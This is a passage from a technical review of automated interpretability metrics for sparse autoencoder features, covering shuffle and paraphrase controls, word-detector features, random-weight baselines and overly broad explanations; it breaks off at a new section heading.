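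Shuffling the explanations had just as strong an effect in other tests. On the OpenAI neurons, Jev's score fell from 0.197 to 0.017. In a detection test on 50 of the GPT-2 features, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.803 to 0.504, which is about chance. The control can also reveal when a scorer isn't working. On the OpenAI neurons, two open models of the same general type as Jev scored 0.012 and 0.000 with the correct explanations, no better than with shuffled ones.

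Whether the cues in Neuronpedia's data affected its published scores is less clear. Chen compared Jev's simulation scores for the 49 features on the stored texts and on the natural windows. The stored-text scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with Jev's scores on natural text and 0.51 with the centre rule's scores. If the position cue had determined the ranking, the correlation with the centre rule should have been the higher of the two. However, the confidence interval for the difference between the correlations just includes zero. Jev scored higher on the stored texts (0.478 against 0.331), but those texts are also shorter and mostly activating, so the cue may not explain the whole gap.

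This test could easily have missed a smaller effect. When Chen tried it on artificial rankings that mixed the two influences, it detected the cue only once the cue's weight reached about 0.6. The test also covered only one scorer and one SAE.

The stored fuzzing verdicts for the first 50 features give some more direct evidence. Each of three language-model scorers accepted nine or ten of its 11 positives that had no mark at the centre, and rejected all five of its negatives that had one. On these few items, the scorers weren't following the centre cue. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks. Their accuracy on a feature rose somewhat with the count rule's accuracy (a rank correlation of about 0.3), but this could be because features with sharp activations are easier for both.

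Chen trained a small text model on these items, using 360 of the features, to predict activations from explanations and stored texts. It scored 0.526 on features it hadn't seen. The same model scored 0.438 when trained without explanations, so most of its performance came from the texts and their layout. On natural windows, the version trained with explanations fell to 0.193. The prompted scorers did not seem to follow the cue, perhaps because a language model that has never had feedback on such items has less opportunity to learn it.

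The proposed repairs address each cue separately:

- Pipelines should cut texts at random positions, so that the peak can fall anywhere.
- They should compute activations with GPT-2's start-of-text token in place. Without it, recomputed activations hardly correlated with Neuronpedia's values (a median of 0.08), and with it the correlation rose to 0.98.
- For fuzzing, each negative should get the marks of a randomly chosen positive of the same length. Any rule about marks that was fixed in advance would then have an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5.
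- Researchers should report the within-text part of a simulation score, and put the best explanation-free rule beside every score.

Chen built the natural windows but only derived the fix for the marks, so nobody yet knows how well language models would do at fuzzing with that fix.

### Rewording the explanation

Shuffling can't separate an explanation's wording from its meaning. A paraphrase is supposed to change the wording but keep the meaning. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tests paraphrases as part of a wider study of what makes scores unstable. The experiments cover SAEs on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with roughly 250 features in each condition. Gemini Flash wrote the main explanations and did all the scoring.

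In the paraphrase experiment, Gemini Flash also paraphrased each explanation three times, with instructions to change the vocabulary and sentence structure but keep exactly the same meaning. It then scored the original and the paraphrases on the same texts. Three other experiments varied the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini), the collection of texts (general web text from two sources, Wikipedia or computer code) and the random draw of activating examples.

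The researchers summarise the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}} .$$

The numerator is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among one feature's scores under different conditions. Suppose features differ from each other with a standard deviation of 0.3, and rewording changes a feature's score with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ICC is then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. If the standard deviation from rewording were also 0.3, the ICC would be 0.5. The estimate can be slightly negative when scores for the same feature agree no better than scores for different features. The researchers count an ICC of at least 0.75 as good and one below 0.5 as poor.

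These are the results for the three main scores, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the explanation | 0.860, 0.930 | 0.824, 0.926 | 0.240, 0.267 |
| Explainer model | 0.568, 0.435 | 0.747, 0.846 | 0.295, 0.129 |
| Collection of texts | 0.028, 0.155 | 0.151, 0.414 | 0.076, 0.018 |
| Draw of examples | −0.021, −0.049 | 0.178, 0.071 | 0.349, 0.162 |

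Rewording the explanations disturbed simulation and detection scores far less than using a new collection of texts or a new draw. Changing the explainer also disturbed simulation scores more than rewording did, but for detection the difference was small. The average scores also suggest that wording matters little. The explainer wrote the original explanation while looking at texts that activate the feature, so the original is more likely than a paraphrase to share words with the test texts. If the scorer had relied on those shared words, paraphrasing should have lowered the average noticeably. On Pythia, paraphrasing lowered the average simulation score from 0.670 to between 0.634 and 0.649, and the average detection score from 0.671 to between 0.660 and 0.663. On Apertus, both averages changed by 0.01 or less. Literal matching could account for the small drop on Pythia, but not for most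 of the score.

The same model wrote and scored the paraphrases, so it may have produced wordings it would itself treat as equivalent. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Pythia with paraphrases by GPT-4o mini, the ICC was 0.797 for simulation and 0.868 for detection, so the finding doesn't depend on Gemini's wording.

The simulation result may also apply only to whole texts. The paper defines simulation as predicting activations token by token, but its printed prompt specifies one number per text. With that prompt, a scorer's correlation with the real activations can reflect only differences between texts, not differences between tokens within a text. If the experiment ran that way, its high ICC shows that paraphrases identify the same texts, but not whether they identify the same tokens.

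The low figures for fuzzing are more likely to come from fuzzing hardly working in this experiment than from the score depending on wording. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* interprets them as evidence of dependence on wording. With the original explanations, the average score was 0.563 on Pythia and 0.526 on Apertus, where guessing would give 0.5. When most answers are close to guesses, the ICC has little real difference between features to detect, however the explanations are worded. The averages also stayed about the same after paraphrasing (0.563 to 0.567 on Pythia), which would be unlikely if the scorer had lost words it depended on.

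The near-chance scores may come from the choice of negatives. This version of fuzzing, like EleutherAI's original, makes negatives by putting wrong marks on texts that activate the feature. EleutherAI reported in 2024 that fuzzing "utterly fails" on the wrongly marked texts, and suspected that the task was too hard. Neuronpedia's stored runs put the wrong marks on non-activating texts, where language models averaged 0.838. A paraphrase test on items like Neuronpedia's, with the mark cues removed, would better show whether fuzzing depends on wording.

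### Redrawing the examples

The draw experiment had the least stable simulation scores. Each of the five draws took 10 texts at random from a feature's 100 top-activating texts, and the explainer wrote a new explanation from them. The new explanations were usually very similar to the old ones, but their scores differed.

Feature 2208 on Pythia is the clearest example. Three of its five explanations appear in the paper as "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Their simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008. The other two were close variants, and one had a simulation score of −0.177. All five scored 0.650 on detection. Differences in wording can't explain a gap of more than 0.7 between identical descriptions. The researchers attribute the gap to the test texts.

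Something else may have gone wrong with simulation in this experiment. On Pythia, the average score over all features ranged from −0.124 in one draw to 0.522 in another, although differences between individual texts should mostly cancel out over some 240 features. Apertus had its lowest average (−0.128) and its highest (0.459) in the same draws as Pythia. This suggests a cause common to all the features, perhaps in how the program selected or ordered the test items. A negative average is also odd, because it means that the predictions tended to go the wrong way.

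The top features changed too, whereas a uniform shift of that kind would lower the ICC without changing which features scored best. The overlap reported in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* suggests that about seven of the ten best features for simulation on Pythia stayed in the top ten after paraphrasing. Between two draws, the overlap was no better than chance, which for lists of ten out of about 240 usually means that they had no feature in common. For detection, the overlap between draws was about twice the chance level on Pythia and no better than chance on Apertus.

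This also affects how to interpret the paraphrase results, because all four versions of an explanation were scored on the same test texts. If a feature happened to get easy texts, all four of its scores were higher. That counts as a stable difference between features and raises the ICC. An ICC of 0.86 therefore means that rewording barely changes the score on a particular set of texts, not that the score would be similar on a new set.

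Scores averaged over a whole SAE are much steadier than scores for individual features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran SAEBench's automated interpretability test five times on one Gemma SAE with different random seeds. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin estimates that a difference of 0.016 between two single runs is large enough to be reliable. The test can therefore give repeatable comparisons between very different SAEs, even though choosing individual features by score may produce a different list each time.

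A repeatable average can still be biased. If every item contains the same cue, or every test omits the same kind of difficult text, every run repeats the error. Chanin checked several other SAEBench measures on artificial data where the true features are known, but couldn't check automated interpretability this way because it needs real text. It also wasn't among the few measures that could reliably separate close variants of one SAE design.

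### What a paraphrase leaves unchanged

A scorer that ignored the explanation would pass the paraphrase test, because no change of wording could affect its answers. Stability under paraphrase is therefore evidence that a scorer reads meaning only if the scorer also fails when given a shuffled explanation. The two tests come from different papers and were run on mostly different scorers. Chen tried shuffling with Jev and Llama 3.1 8B, while the paraphrase results are for Gemini Flash. It would be surprising if Gemini Flash ignored its explanations when those models use theirs, but a single experiment with both controls would settle the question.

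The results are strong evidence that simulation and detection scores don't come from comparing strings. A score could still give a concept credit for the words that usually accompany it, which is the sceptic's main argument. In the "bank" example, "financial institutions" and a paraphrase such as "organisations that take deposits and make loans" would both get a perfect score on the easy test, though both are wrong about the feature.

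A drop in score after paraphrasing can also be misleading, because the scorer may be responding correctly to a change in meaning. One explanation in Neuronpedia's list of recent scores begins with 'The word "trend"' and goes on to related forms such as "trending". If that is what the feature detects, any faithful paraphrase has to keep the word. A version that replaced it with "expressions for a general direction of change" would also cover "tendency" and "drift", so it should score lower if the test texts contained those words.

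To separate the concept from the word, the test has to change the texts and leave the explanation alone. In 2024, EleutherAI suggested replacing the tokens that activate a feature with synonyms that don't. For example, if the feature stops firing when "bank" is replaced with "lender", but the scorer still predicts that it fires, the explanation "financial institutions" loses the credit it kept every time it was paraphrased.

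## Features that respond to single words, and why they score well

Features that detect a single word, like the one that fires on "bank", are common. They are also the easiest to describe, because a scorer given the word can look for it in any test text. An SAE's average score may therefore be high mainly because the SAE contains many single-word features.

### Lookup tables and word patterns

In 2023, Bills and colleagues built a lookup table of a neuron's average activation on each token to measure how far the neuron depends on single words. A program predicts the neuron's activations on a new text by looking up each token and ignoring the surrounding words.

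On the texts that supply the averages, no rule that looks only at the current token can do better. Write $\bar a_v$ for the average activation on token $v$, $n_v$ for the number of times $v$ occurs, and $\bar a$ for the overall average. The table's correlation with the real activations is then

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_v n_v(\bar a_v-\bar a)^2}{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}} .$$

In "We won't stop at the stop sign", the feature's activation was 8 on the first "stop" and 0 everywhere else. A table built from that sentence lists 4 for "stop" and 0 for the other tokens, which gives $r = \sqrt{24/56} \approx 0.65$. The explanation "the word 'stop'" had the same score. An explanation has to include something about context to score higher.

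OpenAI compared the table with GPT-4's explanations layer by layer. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the comparison also included explanations that GPT-4 wrote from the table's top entries instead of from texts. Scores fell in deeper layers. The table also helped researchers find neurons that depend on more than single words. Dan Mossing, an OpenAI researcher, compared neurons with token baselines and found many non-trivial ones, including some that respond to similes. In its project summary, OpenAI called most neurons that scored at least 0.8 "not very interesting".

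A later OpenAI project tried short word patterns as a cheap substitute for English. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, were worried that overly broad explanations would become a bigger problem as SAEs grew and their features became more specific. Checking precision with GPT-4 was too expensive, so they adapted a method called Neuron to Graph, or N2G. For each feature, the program works as follows:

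1. Take up to 16 texts that activate the feature.
2. Cut words from the start of each text until only the shortest ending that still activates the feature at half strength or more is left.
3. Replace each remaining token with a blank. If the feature still fires, treat that position as a wildcard.
4. Collect the resulting patterns and measure their recall on up to 16 other activating texts.

This format fits some features far better than others. For a feature that fires on words for pranks and puns, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For one that fires inside dates, times and other strings of digits, precision was 0.06 and recall was 0.05.

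SAEs with many features, only a few of them active at once, were the easiest to describe with N2G. When more features could be active, the patterns fit worse, but up to a point, single features matched known concepts such as sentiment more closely and each feature affected fewer output tokens. The SAE that is easiest to describe in word patterns is therefore not necessarily the most useful.

N2G's patterns captured more than pairs of adjacent words. When Gao and colleagues replaced the real feature activations in GPT-2 small with the ones N2G predicted, the model kept more of its performance than it did with predictions based on word pairs alone.

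Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that N2G captures only very simple patterns. But they compared explanations with a purely lexical alternative. Detection and fuzzing scores don't include that comparison, and a detection score of 0.9 means less if a list of three words would also score 0.9.

### How common word detectors are

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, counted word detectors in a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common two-token sequences. In layer 8, 76% of the features activated on at least one single token with no context. Some of these features may still depend on context in ordinary text, so 76% is an upper estimate of the share of pure word detectors. A minority of the layer's features didn't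 respond to any of 212,000 common sequences of up to six tokens, and these seemed to have more interesting meanings.

Dooms and Wilhelm attribute the word detectors to an imbalance in the training text. Some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence, so an SAE reduces its reconstruction error most by learning the frequent ones first. This explanation is separate from the argument that the sparsity penalty favours cues that always look the same.

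As the SAEs grew, each feature responded strongly to fewer tokens. This suggests that wider dictionaries have higher interpretability scores in SAEBench partly because they have room for more single-word features, which are easy to explain.

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to put a lookup table inside the SAE. The reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i + b + L(t),$$

where $b$ is a constant and $L(t)$ is a learned vector for the current token $t$. Because the table already supplies what is typical of the token, the features can specialise in what the context adds. In these SAEs, fewer than 5% of the features fired on any single token without context.

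In a blind comparison, Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 features from each of several SAEs for complexity, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. Adding the table to one design raised the features' average complexity from 1.7 to 3.0 and their consistency from 3.4 to 4.2 out of 5. They warn that the samples are small, but the results suggest that the number of word detectors depends partly on the SAE's design.

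### Transformers with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing about meaning, but the same token can still produce similar internal states each time it occurs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used such networks to test what the scores measure. They trained SAEs on the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on altered versions of the same models. The versions differ in their embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the model's input, and in the weights of the later layers:

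| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
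| Control | A new random vector every time a token occurs | Trained |

Most of the SAEs had 64 times as many features as the model's state has dimensions, with 32 active on each token. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 random features and scored the explanations with fuzzing.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the ROC curves for the trained version and the three random versions overlap, while the control is near chance. Detection scores show a similar pattern. The result held when the researchers trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text and when they varied the size and sparsity of the SAEs on a smaller model.

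The random versions scored relatively worse in the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This helps reconcile the result with earlier work at Anthropic, where the scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers. The narrowing gap is inconvenient because researchers need automated scores most for larger models.

Poor SAE training can lower the scores, even though they hardly depend on whether the underlying model has learned anything. When Heap and colleagues trained SAEs for the one-billion-parameter model on only a million tokens, the scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers and much lower in later ones.

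The control helps show what the scores depend on. It keeps the trained layers but removes any stable link between a token and its vector, and the scores fall to about chance. In the largest model, the scores barely change in the random versions, which keep that link but remove the learning. The control is an extreme case because the trained layers had never received such input, so it doesn't prove that learning adds nothing. Clues in the marks are unlikely to have produced the high scores, since the same program marked the control's texts.

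Some simple algebra shows how a random layer can preserve word features. Suppose the input is a sum of a few active ingredients, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z .$$

The directions have changed, but the list of active ingredients, $z$, is the same. If one ingredient marks the word "papers", a later SAE can still find it. Real networks also contain steps that aren't multiplications, and in toy experiments these sometimes made the outputs look even sparser than the inputs. Heap and colleagues don't settle how much of their result comes from structure the random layers preserve and how much from structure they add.

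The features they print from random models mostly fit this account. One fires on "papers" in all three of its printed examples, another on "trainers", and another on "tasks". Llama's explanation for the first names the word "papers" and then lists the kinds of document the word can refer to.

Other explanations describe a concept when the feature appears to respond to a single word. Feature 98924, in a random model with trained embeddings, fires on "small" in its three printed examples, and Llama's explanation begins "Adjectives describing size". That label could be partly right, because trained embeddings of related words tend to be similar. Feature 15633, in a model with random embeddings, fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Nothing in that model connects "Stark" with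 authority, so Llama must have supplied the concept.

### Token distribution entropy

Heap and colleagues also looked for a number that would separate word detectors from other features. They took the texts that activate a feature most strongly and added up its activation on each distinct token. If $p_v$ is the share of the total that falls on token $v$, the token distribution entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v .$$

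Suppose a feature has 90% of its activation on "papers" and 10% on "paper". Its entropy $H$ is $0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 \approx 0.47$ bits. A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activation evenly among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. The effective number of tokens, $2^H$, is about 1.4 for the first feature, 1 for the second and 8 for the third.

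In the trained models, entropy rises from layer to layer, as we would expect if later features depend less on particular words. In the random models, entropy tends to be lower and doesn't rise with depth. The control has high entropy throughout because its tokens have no fixed vectors for a feature to detect.

The relation between entropy and fuzzing score also differs between the random and trained versions of the largest model. In the random versions, features with higher entropy, meaning more widely spread activation, tend to have lower scores, so the high scores come mainly from features that respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained version, the correlation is weaker, and some features have both high entropy and high scores, which a single word can't explain. The trained model clearly has features that the random ones lack, even though the average score doesn't show the difference.

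Low entropy doesn't always mean that a feature is a simple word detector. The feature that fires on "stop" only after a negation depends on grammar, yet it has an entropy of 0, the same as a feature that fires on every "stop". A feature that fires equally on eight common prepositions has an entropy of 3 bits without being especially abstract. The measure also uses only a feature's strongest activations, which can be misleading. The feature that seemed from its strongest activations to be about buffers also fired on "Buffy". Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and don't present entropy as a direct measure of abstractness.

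### Partly random autoencoders

Another baseline leaves the language model alone and randomises parts of the SAE. Most SAEs have an encoder, which determines when each feature fires and how strongly, and a decoder, which holds the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried three restrictions:

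- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets them move only a limited distance. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.
- The frozen encoder has random directions for detecting features. The SAE learns only the activation threshold and the decoder.

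The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features per SAE. The interpretability score came from a detection test on 200 random features, with 50 activating and 50 random texts per feature. GPT-4o mini wrote the explanations and scored them. The best restricted SAEs averaged 0.87 accuracy, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also report two measures that don't use explanations. Sparse probing finds the single feature that best separates texts with a known property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. Causal editing copies feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan without changing its other facts about the city. These are the results for one SAE design, along with explained variance, the share of variation in the model's states that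 the SAE reproduces:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract summarises this as 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The two comparisons use different baselines, and neither baseline does well on both measures. Across two Gemma layers and one Llama layer, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The abstract's "competitive" is a fair description of the restricted SAEs, but its "match" is a little strong.

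The interpretability result is also less surprising than it may seem, because an explanation's score depends on when the feature fires. The encoder determines this, and it can learn freely in both decoder baselines. The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction orthogonal to that start. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional state typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$.

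The frozen encoder is the more demanding test for scores based on activation, and trained SAEs clearly outperform it. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7, but that is still a lot for features with random directions, and some of them had abstract descriptions. Because the model under study is trained, even a random direction can pick up something the model has learned. Korznikov and colleagues didn't measure how many of these features respond to single words, so their result doesn't by itself show that word detectors are responsible for the scores. They present it as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

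### Correct labels and misleading averages

A correct label for a word detector arguably deserves its high score even in a random network, and a metric that lowered the score because the network was random would be worse. Heap and colleagues partly agree, since they accept that an SAE may be faithfully describing the simple computation that a random network performs.

For correct labels, the reply seems right, but people draw the wrong conclusion from the average. Suppose word detectors score 0.95 in two SAEs. In the first SAE, 40% of the features are word detectors and the rest average 0.75, so the overall average is 0.83. In the second, 80% are word detectors and the rest average 0.70, so the overall average is 0.90. The second SAE scores higher although it has fewer context-dependent features and worse explanations for them.

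Reporting scores separately for low-entropy and high-entropy features would expose this, and so would stating the share of word detectors beside the average. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which studies SAEs whose features describe stretches of text rather than single tokens, takes a similar approach. Its interpretability score combines $r^+$, the share of active texts that the explanation matches, with $r^-$, the share of inactive texts that it correctly rejects:

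$$I = \frac{2r^+r^-}{r^+ + r^-} .$$

An explanation that matches everything scores 0, but the explanation "the word 'papers'" can still score a perfect 1. The paper therefore includes a separate census of high-level features, excluding those that a surface rule, such as an exact token or fixed phrase, would explain. The census doesn't affect the average.

The reply doesn't cover labels that are wrong. "Adjectives describing size" would probably score well on fuzzing for a feature that fires only on "small", because the scorer would accept every "small" and reject most randomly marked words. The label wouldn't deserve that score, and separating features by entropy wouldn't fix the problem. Heap and colleagues' averages include both correct and wrong labels, and they print too few features to estimate the proportion of each.

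### Odd-one-out tests

Since an explanation can be wrong, one option is to score features without one. Paulo and Belrose show a judge four texts that activate a feature and one "intruder" that doesn't, and ask which is the intruder. They highlight the active tokens in the four texts and random tokens in the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. When the researchers judged 105 features themselves, they were right 64% of the time, and 78% when the four texts came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs.

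This test avoids giving undeserved credit for a wrong concept, because it involves no label. But a feature that responds to a single word makes the task about as easy as it can get. If the highlighted word is "papers" in four texts and "yesterday" in the fifth, the judge can pick out the fifth without knowing what the feature means. Language-model judges' scores on this test correlated at 0.78 with fuzzing scores and 0.56 with detection scores, so the test largely favours the same features as fuzzing.

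Paulo and Belrose propose an alternative that uses less compute. It replaces the judge with a small embedding model and measures whether a feature's activating texts resemble one another more than they resemble other texts. Its scores correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.87. The embedding model needed special training first, probably because it couldn't otherwise interpret the highlighting. A highlighted word shared across the activating texts would raise the score on this measure too.

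The most direct evidence comes from an odd-one-out test on Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each amino acid serves as a token. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 141 features over 5,640 trials and compared it with a simple rule based only on which amino acids are highlighted.

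The rule was right in 36.3% of trials and Claude in 34.3%. Claude identified the intruder at least half the time for 17 features, and the rule did so for 16 of the same 17. Much of what the test found was therefore consistent amino-acid identity, the biological equivalent of a repeated word. The prompt had told Claude to start from amino-acid identity, which may have strengthened the effect. Proteins also have only about 20 common amino acids, while a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. The percentages may not carry over to text, though the test probably has the same weakness there.

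A feature could pass the test on identity alone without being simple. Ten of the 17 that passed fired on at most 18% of the occurrences of their preferred amino acid. One of these ten depends on context, like the "stop" feature. It responds to histidine in a particular three-part sequence, and in proteins that contain this sequence it fired on no other histidine.

Jedryszek and Crook consider amino-acid identity a legitimate thing for a feature to detect, but they recommend intruders with the same amino acid for anyone interested in context. For text, that would mean four examples in which a feature fires on "stop" and a fifth that contains "stop" but doesn't activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose ran a partial version of this test, in which all five texts activate the feature but the intruder does so at a different strength. With four texts from the strongest tenth and an intruder from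 the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked the intruder 51% of the time. But weak activations can fall on different words from strong ones, so this test doesn't isolate context.

A pure word detector fires wherever its word occurs, so it has no matched intruders. If a long search found none, that would be good evidence that the feature detects only the word.

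## Wrong explanations that still score well

Completely wrong explanations rarely score well. When Paulo and colleagues gave their scorer random explanations, the median score was 0.51 for both detection and fuzzing, barely above guessing. The wrong explanations that do score well usually cover what activates the feature, but also cover other things that the test texts happen not to contain.

### Explanations that are too broad

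Huang and colleagues describe an imaginary neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Such a mistake is hard to catch with random texts. OpenAI's test uses five, but if one text in a thousand contains "2001", it would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including one.

Even including one would make little difference. Suppose that each of the five top-activating texts contains "2000" once, that the neuron always fires equally strongly, and that the simulator predicts this same strength for both years. If $k$ of the five random texts contain "2001" once, the simulation score is

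$$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{5}{5+k}} .$$

The score is 1, 0.91, 0.85 and 0.79 when $k$ is 0, 1, 2 and 3. The wrong explanation therefore scores above 0.8 unless at least three of the five random texts contain "2001", and the chance of that is about one in a hundred million.

The "don't stop" neuron is a real example of the same mistake. Gao and colleagues report that an explanation covering every "stop" gets a high score, yet most of the texts it covers may not activate the neuron. Suppose 0.1% of texts contain "stop" after a negation and 1% contain it without one. The explanation "the word 'stop'" then has a precision of 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. In a detection test with random negatives, a scorer using that explanation would accept every positive and reject 99% of the negatives, for a balanced accuracy of 0.995.

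If an explanation covers every text that activates the feature and a share $q$ of those that don't, its balanced accuracy with random negatives is $1 - q/2$. Being too broad therefore lowers the score only when the extra things covered are common in ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires in passages about food. Given only the texts that activate the feature most strongly, the explainer produced an explanation about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. Given texts from the whole range of activations, it produced an explanation about tokens that come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That explanation fits almost any English sentence, and it scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing.

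The formula also helps explain why Gao and colleagues were worried about larger SAEs. Suppose a larger SAE replaces the "stop" feature with two equally common features, one for "don't stop" and one for "can't stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" now has a precision of about 4.5% for each feature, half what it was, but its balanced accuracy is still 0.995.

### Testing high-scoring explanations on new sentences

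To find out how common such mistakes are, Huang and colleagues audited the neurons that OpenAI's method had explained best. By their count, about 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. They drew 300 of these at random and assembled two sets of sentences for each:

- To find things that the explanation covers but that don't activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation, and put each in a sentence.
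- To find things that activate the neuron but that the explanation doesn't cover, they searched a large corpus for phrases on which the neuron fires. They kept the surrounding sentences and asked GPT-3.5 whether each phrase fitted the explanation.

A manual check found more than 95% of the sentences valid. Most of the errors involved spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly because it reads tokens, not letters, so a string-matching program was used for explanations about spelling. Ambiguous sentences were also removed.

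The two sets give the explanation's precision and recall over phrases, and the F1 score combines them as

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, so it is high only when both are high. The explanations averaged 0.64 for precision, 0.50 for recall and 0.56 for F1. The same explanations paired with random neurons had an average F1 of 0.00. The explanations therefore contained real information about their neurons, but more than a third of the phrases that should have activated a neuron did not.

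The paper prints some of the failures:

| Explanation | The neuron fired on | The neuron did not fire on |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" |
| Four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" |
| Reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" |
| Names of mathematicians, scientists and artists | "Einstein" | "Stephen Hawking" |

In each case, the explanation names a category, but the neuron responded to one member of it and not to another. We would expect this if GPT-4 generalized from a few recurring words to the category they belong to. Each entry comes from a single sentence, though, so it doesn't prove that the neuron never fires on "Thursday".

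Another example fits that pattern less well. The explanation was 'the word "most"' and words related to comparison. The neuron fired on "most" in a sentence about "most people", but not in "She is the most talented artist in the group". Even the part of the explanation that names a single word was too broad, because the neuron also depends on context.

The low recall is less damaging than the low precision. The neuron for days of the week fired in a sentence about Philadelphia, and the one for years fired in a sentence about improving a website. Neither sentence fits the explanation, but Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so even a weak response to an unrelated word lowered recall. OpenAI had claimed only that an explanation scoring above 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". The zero threshold also raised the precision figure, because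 even a weak response to a phrase counted as a success.

Precision also depends on how much weight each phrase gets. The test weights all 20 phrases equally, even if some hardly ever occur in ordinary text. In the imaginary case, the precision of "year 2000 and 2001" is 0.5 if the test uses both years equally often, but it would be 0.9 on a corpus where "2000" was nine times as common as "2001". The corpus figure is more relevant to predicting when the neuron will fire on ordinary text, while equal weights are better for deciding whether the neuron represents years in general or one particular year.

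Some explanations are too vague to define exactly what they cover. More than 30% of those OpenAI published contain the phrase "related to". One is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean Italian food, pizza toppings or both. Its precision therefore depends on how GPT-3.5 interprets it. This ambiguity rarely affects scores on random negatives, because few of them mention anything close to pizza.

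Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's original score, which suggests that within this top-scoring group, a higher score is no reason to trust an explanation more. This doesn't show that the score is useless in general, because all 300 explanations scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is usually weaker over such a narrow range.

Huang and colleagues also considered whether an explanation might describe a group of neurons better than a single one. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of 16 neurons with similar explanations, and it reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons. Most of the improvement therefore came from using more neurons. In a separate experiment, they intervened on neurons to test whether the explanations predicted causal effects.

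There is a little similar evidence for SAE features. In 2024, EleutherAI tried "generation scoring", in which a model writes ten texts that should activate a feature according to its explanation, and the score is the number that do. For a significant fraction of 300 explanations of GPT-2 features, the texts failed to activate the feature. EleutherAI suggested that the explanations might lack essential context or that the model might have written poor texts. Generation scoring has the opposite weakness to simulation, because an explanation that is too narrow can get full marks. If the explanation is "'stop' after 'don't'", all ten texts will contain "don't stop" and activate the feature, and none will show that it also fires on "won't stop".

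### Adding and removing labels on purpose

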